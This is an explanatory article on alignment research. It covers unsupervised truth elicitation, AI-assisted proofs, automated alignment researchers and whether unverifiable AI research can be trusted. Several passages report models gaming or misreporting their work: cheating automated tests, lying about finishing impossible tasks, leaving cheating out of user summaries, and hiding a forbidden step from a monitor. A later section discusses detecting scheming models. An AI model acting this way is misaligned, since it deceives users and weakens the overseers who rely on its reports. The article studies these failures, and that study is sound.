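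To find the method's limits, Wen and colleagues asked a model which of two poems was better and counted the one that mentioned the sun as correct. The model did no better than chance. The method can find only salient concepts, which are those the model readily uses to sort the examples. Their blog post, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, adds that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because the prompt must hold many labelled examples. They used a modified version for the assistant.

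*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why such methods can work. The most coherent labels are those a pretrained model can describe most briefly, so choosing them favors simple explanations. But the simplest explanation isn't always the truth. Suppose a model assigns each of 1,000 labels a probability of 90% when the labels are true, and 99% when they match the opinions of a professor mentioned in the prompt. The log-probabilities sum to about −105 and −10, so the professor's opinions score higher. Checking for contradictions wouldn't help, because the professor's opinions are consistent with each other.

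### When something stands out more than the truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness and two others. They argue that earlier tests were often too easy because true and false examples were balanced, every question had a definite answer, and no feature of the data stood out more than truth. They built datasets that each lacked one of these advantages.

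All the methods they tested had Llama 3.1 models judge statements without written reasoning. Apart from simple baselines and some methods trained on correct labels for comparison, the main ones were:

- Bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found its labels similar in accuracy to those from ICM, at much lower cost.
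- CCS, which adds "yes" and "no" to each statement and finds a linear probe that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores.
- PCA, which uses the direction in which the "yes" and "no" activations differ most from one example to the next.
- An easy-to-hard probe, trained on correct labels for statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to the harder task.

For the first challenge, Canavan and colleagues gave a model with 8 billion weights pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think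 the professor's view lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient of the three changes.

Another test used politicians' statements with uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except a combination of many PCA probes still matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. On a set of online comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

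### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Real data is often unbalanced. For example, a company that wants to detect malicious code may have almost nothing but harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

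When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which the balance doesn't affect because it never uses those examples. The probe scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, for which CCS scored 0.75 when the data was balanced. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that performance was already poor on balanced data, partly because features such as length stood out more than safety.

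Unbalanced data didn't always hurt performance. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, because their processing of the activations should have removed the information about truth in both cases.

For the third challenge, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the politics. If $G$ is the set of maths scores and $P$ the set of political scores, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the measure of relative confidence is

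$$\frac{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\text{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

Relative confidence is 50% when the maths and political scores have identical distributions. If the averages are equal but the maths scores have a variance of 1 and the political scores a variance of 0.1, it is about 91%. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%.

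A low figure can have different causes. If the variances stay the same but the averages are 2 apart, the figure drops to 32%, even though the political scores are still tightly grouped. Something similar happened with CCS, which mostly separated maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting failed in a more worrying way, because it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

### Did combining methods help?

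Canavan and colleagues hoped to improve the results in two ways. The first was to train a single probe on the unlabelled hard data and the labelled easy data together, so that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. The second was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in case some of them tracked the truth even if the most obvious one didn't. They weighted each probe either by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the number comparisons.

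Combining PCA probes avoided the confusion between accuracy and political leaning but didn't help with the online comments. None of the combinations scored above 0.75 on the commands when the training data was almost entirely safe, and none showed the right difference in confidence between maths and politics. Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique performed reliably well on any of the three challenges.

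The researchers used labelled data to choose which layer of the network to probe and, for the unsupervised probes, which end of the scale meant "true", an advantage that a developer with no answers wouldn't have. Other conditions made the tests harder. The models were small by current standards and couldn't reason before answering, and comparing numbers is a very narrow kind of easy training. However, adding more easy datasets made little difference in a preliminary test on GSM8K. The study didn't include fine-tuning, so it didn't test the full ICM method or the kind of weak-to-strong training that Burns and colleagues used.

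A good score on a standard test does little to show whether a method has found the truth or something that usually goes along with it. Where nobody has the correct answers, a failure to find the truth could also go unnoticed.

### What models do when a task is impossible

Some tests give a model a programming task that can't be done honestly and record what it does. The right response is to say so. The best-known figures from 2026 are 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5, but they measure different things.

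Anthropic's evaluation measures how often a model tries to cheat the automated tests that check its code. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results for five models, with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
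| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 attempts per model. If so, the margin of error on 45% is about 15 points either way, and the differences in the first column could easily be due to chance. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is too large for that.

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive behaviour on Apollo's other tests of covert action.

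Openly admitted cheating on the tests would count against a model in Anthropic's evaluation but not in Apollo's. Reporting success on unfinished work would count against it in Apollo's, but perhaps not in Anthropic's. The tasks and instructions also differed, so the two figures don't show which model is more honest, and comparisons within each evaluation are safer.

The type of task matters too. *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible tasks using a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time, or 3.8% when told not to. Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time without the instruction and 31.6% with it.

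The published evidence on newer models is less direct. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 list no separate test on impossible tasks in their tables of contents, though both include tests of overconfidence and of uncritically reporting flawed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flaws in code unreported.

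GPT-5.6, OpenAI's next model, did worse than GPT-5.5 on related measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes a greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 1 in 400 real programming tasks from OpenAI employees. This rate isn't comparable with the 29% either, because most everyday tasks are possible to complete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other publicly tested model in tests by METR, an independent evaluator.

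These cases are clearer evidence of dishonesty than wrong answers to hard questions, because the model had the correct information and did not report it. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol often left its cheating out of the summaries it wrote for users, even though its private reasoning described the same behaviour as cheating.

Transformer reports that OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards could easily encourage that. If a task is impossible and only an answer that passes the check is rewarded, admitting failure gets a reward of 0, while a faked answer gets 1 with probability $q$. Faking therefore has a higher expected reward whenever $q$ is above zero.

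A developer could remove this incentive by giving a reward $r$, larger than $q$, for admitting failure. This works well if the model can detect when an attempt has failed, because it can try first and admit failure afterwards. If it can't, it gets more reward by giving up whenever its chance of success is below $r$. With $r=0.2$, it would learn to give up on questions it could solve one time in ten, which are among the most useful questions to train on.

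## How far do these systems get on long research problems?

In mathematics, these systems can now solve some famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and an OpenAI model worked out how fast a computer can multiply very large matrices. AI agents have also done better than human researchers on some machine-learning experiments. In all of these cases, a program could check or at least score the result.

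Unlike an exam question, a research question often changes as the work goes on. Someone who can't prove a statement may prove a weaker one, or discover that the original is false. Feedback can also come later than on an exam, because an approach may look promising for months before it fails. Many choices along the way, such as which special case to try first or when to give up on an idea, have no answer key.

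### Three ways to use a model on research

The simplest way to use a model on a research problem is to ask once and take the answer. OpenAI did this on a large scale with an unreleased model and published the results on 6 October 2026. The company posed about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is about one group for every eleven problems, so a single request about one open problem would probably have produced nothing worth publishing. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

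Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but the rest may contain undiscovered errors.

A person can instead ask a series of questions, choosing each one after reading the previous answer. The model then works on shorter problems, and the person makes many of the decisions that have no answer key. Alpöge worked with Claude in roughly this way.

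The third way is to give an agent a goal and let it choose its own questions. It may then answer a different question from the one it was given. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that the attempt unintentionally led to a new result. The model raised a known lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. This is a good outcome in research, although it would count as a failure on an exam. The model also offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings.

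Agents can also work for much longer than three hours. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and another 17 hours putting their proof into Lean.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeros of a function that controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Most mathematicians believed it, but nobody could prove it.

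Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement for a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a chain of mathematical transformations replaced this technique, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum of length $X$. A sum with a million terms would therefore need about a thousand links.

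By his own account, Alpöge contributed the direction. He saw that two quite different ideas might work together, because they did in a much simpler "toy" problem, and he led the work to a setting where they could do so again. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

It is hard to tell how much his guidance mattered. The August attempt is a rough comparison, since Claude had the same goal and didn't reach it. But Alpöge's timeline of the discovery begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the later attempt had more to build on. It may also have used a better model.

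Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper that a person could read. (He mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but this was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026).) Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement written in it, but not that this statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after checking four things:

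1. The statement is correct. Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the hypothesis, and specialists had examined the wording carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

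*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of one set of checks, which shows that all 175,187 parts of the code passed. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent only ran ordinary programs, which other people also ran, so the evidence doesn't rest on Claude's opinion of the proof.

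Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before they knew why. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*) that he did not yet understand the proof and still had to "do the work".

### The matrix multiplication exponent

In this problem, a matrix is a square table of numbers, and multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes about $n^\omega$ operations for large $n$. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the best known method had reached about 2.371. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries.

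OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4. On 24 November the company published a 111-page proof that no method can do better, which Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes. More precisely, any method needs at least

$$\left\lceil \tfrac12\, n^{9/4} \right\rceil$$

multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For $n=10{,}000$, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications by the school method and 100 million entries in the answer.

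The proof works by contradiction. If the exponent were below 9/4, a computer could check several separate lists for repeated entries with fewer operations than that task is known to need. This outline comes from a Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), which adds that an unnamed internal model prepared the manuscript. OpenAI's staff seem to have contributed mainly the choice of problem, although the company has published less about this than Alpöge did about his work.

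Lean checks the proof only for methods that don't use division, but the paper's statement also allows division. The gap is probably small, because Strassen showed in the 1970s that division gives little advantage in computations of this kind with ordinary numbers.

The result also contradicted what many experts believed. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He had expected any lower bound above 2 to be almost as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

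The manuscript also contained an important result that OpenAI hadn't announced. As a step in the argument, the model proved that a circuit for detecting duplicates in a list of $n$ items needs at least $n(\log n)^a$ logic gates, for some positive constant $a$. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to $n$. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed the result while reading the paper, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had seen its significance. Somebody still has to recognise that a step is important, even after a proof checker has confirmed that it is valid.

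### What the proofs show about harder questions

These models did not just repeat answers from their training data, because nobody had those answers. The matrix result is particularly good evidence of this, since a model imitating expert opinion would have tried to prove that the exponent was 2. In 2024 Sun and colleagues used the Millennium Prize Problems as their example of questions beyond human supervision, and two years later AI systems had solved two of them.

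But the proofs don't measure easy-to-hard generalisation. Neither company has published its models' training data, so outsiders can't tell how large the jump in difficulty was. The models may have been trained on thousands of research-level theorems, with rewards from a proof checker. The Riemann hypothesis would still be harder than those theorems, but the jump would be much smaller than from school mathematics. There is also no comparison with the same model before this training, or with one trained on other questions.

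The answers could also be checked. A grader that accepts even 0.1% of wrong solutions becomes unreliable when right ones are very rare, as the earlier calculation showed. A proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, so a system can fail thousands of times and still produce a correct one. Without such a checker, users of the same model, with the same success rate, would have to sort through thousands of wrong answers.

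Famous successes are also a selected sample. OpenAI's figure of roughly 4,000 attempted problems gives some idea of how many attempts fail, but for the Riemann hypothesis, no one has published a count of similar projects that failed.

Success in mathematics might not carry over to other kinds of research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Machine learning experiments partly test whether success carries over, because the data is noisy, trials are costly, and the researcher has to decide what to try next.

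### Agents that choose their own experiments

In the weak-to-strong experiment described earlier, people set the goal, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 chose the hypotheses and experiments. These agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents' methods worked less well on new programming data.

Anthropic says the agents worked for a total of 800 hours at about \$22 an hour, or about \$17,600, which is a small expense for most laboratories. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day for their seven days, they spent about 112 hours, so the agents had roughly seven times as long.

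Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's activations. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered just under three times as much as the researchers, which would be somewhat less than 70%. Making the agents follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning and then writing code also hurt their progress. When they could choose how to work, they ran small tests before committing to large ones.

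Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste (a sense of which ideas are likely to work). This is plausible when each experiment is quick and produces a reliable score, but much less plausible for a project that takes a year and can be tried only once. Anthropic notes that it chose this problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are less tidy.

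### Repairing ten kinds of misbehaviour

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave newer agents a broader task. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, one kind at a time. Several public tests already existed for each kind.

The work started with a survey of earlier research by four agents. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

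1. Read the survey and the results so far, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude, which rejected it if it used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the score for the other agents.

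For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

where 1 is a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five tests, which punishes uneven progress. For example, shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. Methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions didn't count.

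| Misbehaviour | Model | Methods tried | Possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a goal (reward hacking) | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
| Stating what it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
| Helping with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Letting a person's group affect its answers | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
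| Revealing private information | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Seeking power | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
| Answering confidently when unsure | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

The best methods also improved results on a further test that the agents never saw, for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence than the scores in the table, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. Methods that the agents tuned on only one test did not generalise.

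Two of the three weakest results concern problems from the previous section: answering confidently when unsure and agreeing with a mistaken user. The large improvement on the deception tests is encouraging, but those tests compared the model's statements with answers the researchers had, so they can't show whether a model would be honest about something nobody can check.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems, after up to eight hours of work. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to pass it. They don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers submitted each idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem.

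In a second, fairer comparison, an agent started from one of the human ideas in 30 new runs and chose its own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores, so the agents gained little from a person's first suggestion on problems with ready-made tests. They may still have needed human research, since agents in both groups had read the same published work. People had also chosen the problems and the tests.

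The agents sometimes cheated despite the monitor. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The true rate may be higher because this figure includes only detected cases.

Each cycle began in a fresh session, and the agent used a file of notes to carry over what it had learned. A 48-hour project was therefore a series of short experiments, most of which gave feedback within about an hour. This design avoids much of what makes long research difficult, so it is a good way to use current agents but a limited test of how they would manage without it.

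### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, the independent evaluator mentioned earlier, measures progress by the time that tasks take people. It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones a model can also complete. It then fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

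where $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half of the time, and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In METR's first study, from March 2025, the best model had a horizon of just under an hour. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only about 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, so these figures are now far out of date.

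The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the 2025 figures corresponds to $b\approx 1$. If newer models follow the same curve, one with a 50% horizon of 24 hours would complete 80% of 6-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 15 minutes. A one-day horizon therefore doesn't mean that a user can rely on the model to complete a day's work.

Measuring the newest models has become harder. Transformer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its testers couldn't measure it. Counting a cheated task as a success makes the horizon look too long, and counting it as a failure may hide an ability the model has. Measuring longer horizons also requires longer tasks, which are expensive to create and which skilled people have to complete first.

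METR's tasks come with clear instructions and everything the model needs, and a program can usually score the result. A research project may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, and its goal may change halfway through. A model's success rate on such projects could be much lower than its time horizon on METR's tasks suggests.

It could also be higher on some problems. No person had proved the Riemann hypothesis before Claude and Alpöge did, so the task had no human completion time and could not be placed on METR's scale.

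## When can an answer to a research question be trusted if nobody can check it?

People can reasonably trust an answer nobody can check only if they have good evidence about the system that produced it, and the methods for getting that evidence are still weak. Researchers have debated this mostly about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI companies plan to have agents do a growing share of this research. Some of its conclusions, such as that a new model is safe to release, are hard to check before people act on them.

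### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria for success. For example, experts can agree on whether a proof is valid. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a paper's findings imply.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, although it is hard to write a rule for doing so. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call a fuzzy task "hard to supervise" if people's judgements of it are systematically flawed. They argue that we can learn little about such tasks from how well current models write, because people judge writing fairly reliably and can therefore train models on it directly.

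Scientists have often misjudged hard questions. In the 19th century most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Scientists often recover from such mistakes, but only when somebody can run a decisive experiment and the mistake does no lasting harm in the meantime.

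Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check a score. In "normal science", they use experiments or mathematics and have a good track record. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and disagreements can last for centuries. Relativity required conceptual insight, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. Alignment research includes all three kinds. Reducing a model's rate of cheating on a test is number-go-up work, while deciding whether a large collection of such results makes the model safe is mostly conceptual.

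### How honest research could give a false answer

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

Their argument starts from the fact that developers can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to run safer tests and judge what the results imply, and that judgment is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

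Agents learn that kind of judgement from people. If people consistently misjudge something, training teaches the agents the same error, and human reviewers then fail to notice it. Suppose reviewers can recognise 90 of the 100 most common kinds of mistake but never the other ten. Rewarding the work they approve would gradually remove the 90 and leave the ten. The reviewers would find almost nothing wrong and might trust the agents more than they should.

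Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI agents to be harder to find than those of human researchers, who also want approval. Training pushes agents towards approval more strongly, and agents make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more work than reviewers have time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

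The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues support part of this. Student models copied most of their supervisor's mistakes when those mistakes were perfectly predictable. But the claim that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research is a prediction, and whether it comes true depends on how developers train the agents and review their work.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

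Several correct results can also lead to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any research, that the model is scheming. Ten papers then each report a test that the model passed. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model passes half of the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

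Now suppose that every test relies on the assumption that the model can't tell when it is being tested, and that there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every test. After $n$ passed tests, the chance that the model is scheming is

$$\frac{0.2\left[0.1+0.9\,(0.5)^n\right]}{0.2\left[0.1+0.9\,(0.5)^n\right]+0.8}.$$

For ten tests, the risk is about 2.5%, a hundred times the first estimate. Each paper may have reported its own result correctly. Another hundred papers of the same kind would leave the risk at 2.4%, but a single test that didn't need the assumption would cut it to about 1.2%.

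The answer depends almost entirely on how likely the shared assumption is to be false. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, the risk after ten tests would be about 0.3%. Nobody can look up the chance that the assumption is false, and reviewers may not notice that the papers share it. The links between papers can also change suddenly, for instance when a new model gains an ability that all the earlier tests had ruled out.

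In most fields, later work would expose a wrong answer. A mistake about a new battery material wastes time and money, but somebody will eventually discover it by building the battery. A false safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to get these judgements right the first time. This part of their argument applies to few other research questions.

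### Training on a task that people can judge

If people can't judge the task that matters (the true task), they can train agents on a related task that they can judge, called a training proxy. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts those results well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

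For the skill to carry over, three things have to be true:

1. Agents that do well on the proxy also do well on the true task.
2. This link still holds when the agents move from training to real use.
3. The agents' performance doesn't drop when they make that move.

The first condition could easily fail in the honesty example. Suppose the existing tests contain only questions with known answers. An agent could learn to predict the results perfectly and then design more tests of the same kind. Those tests would not detect a model that answers truthfully only when somebody can check, and the agent's excellent score on the proxy would not reveal the problem.

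Nobody can measure the first condition directly either. That would require scoring the agent's experiments by whether they really reveal honesty, and people who could do that reliably could train on those scores instead of a proxy. As in the example of the diamond in the vault, the training results fit both an agent that has learned what is true and one that has learned what its graders believe.

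Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the other two conditions, because developers can keep training a model while people use it. That seems too optimistic about the second one, because further training on the proxy can keep an agent good at the proxy without showing that the proxy still matches the true task.

### The case for going ahead

Clymer (2025), in a blog post on training AI for truth-seeking, proposes that graders reward agents for taking effective steps to improve their beliefs. A grader who doesn't know whether a theory is right may still see that an agent looked for contrary evidence or corrected an earlier error. This is his answer to the objection that people who don't know how to do the research will only teach AI to repeat their bad ideas. Agents would learn the habit of improving their beliefs on work that is easy to grade and then apply it to work that isn't. The method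 is worth using if it leads to better conclusions than people would reach without it.

He accepts that his plan could fail. An agent might know far more than any person about the effects of a minimum wage and still tell politicians what they want to hear, because its training rewarded reasoning that seemed sound to people. The plan therefore needs agents that are mostly earnest at the start and stay that way as the work gets harder.

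In the comments on the post, Jeremy Gillen objected that an agent can also learn to look like a truth-seeker. He pointed out that the "slop" critics worry about is work with subtle faults that take time and expertise to find. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for such faults will find them, to the extent that people find them during training. That is a good answer for faults that experts would notice given enough time, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody notices, the kind that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

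Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical part of alignment research first. Experiments give feedback on that work, and other sciences have similar evaluation problems, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them. Developers could then use large numbers of automated researchers to find out which methods of evaluating conceptual research are effective. He is cautiously optimistic that this wouldn't require any major conceptual advance that nobody can test.

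He also points out that people can evaluate the process behind an answer as well as the answer itself. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputation and how other physicists reviewed it. For AI, this means studying how a model's behaviour changes as tasks get harder. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model at level 1, test it at level 2, and use the result as evidence about level 3.

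The most direct use of easy-to-hard experiments is to judge whether to trust answers that nobody can check. But a model that has learned to say what its graders believe could pass the test at level 2 and fail at level 3. To check for this, researchers can train a model on non-experts' judgements and have experts grade it on questions that the non-experts get wrong. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks like these, which only people without the right training find hard to judge.

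Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI focused on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with known labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning don't help. He still thinks agents can do much of alignment research, because people can often make it measurable. For example, they can score weak supervision methods by the performance gap recovered, or have one agent try to provoke misbehaviour in a model while another rates what happens. Chen and colleagues later showed that agents can make real progress when such scores exist. But the value of a score depends on the quality of the test, and the performance gap recovered measures only how well a method does on stand-ins for the questions that nobody can answer.

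Leike also argues that developers only need to build an automated researcher that is as good as the best human researchers and more trustworthy. It could then work on the harder problem of controlling systems far beyond human ability. Human researchers should be able to follow its work, since alignment research is their own field. If it can't judge which ideas are promising, it could try many of them, keep the interesting results and replicate the most important ones. But repetition, like voting, can't correct a mistake that every attempt shares.

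Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, made a similar objection in a published exchange with Leike. He argued that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that this safeguard would fail if copies of one model did most of the research. He added that fuzzy judgement enters every part of the work, including which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't check it separately. He expected these judgements to become less reliable as models surpass human abilities, because there will be fewer human examples to learn from.

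Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, and they could change the agents' instructions when they notice a pattern of mistakes. He thought most of the small judgements don't matter much. He said that for human-level research, developers can collect examples from human researchers. He also called performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

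His answer works for errors that people can recognise once they see enough of them, but it is weaker for errors that the agents and their reviewers share. The two sides agree about much of the problem and differ mainly over how many important errors will be shared in this way.

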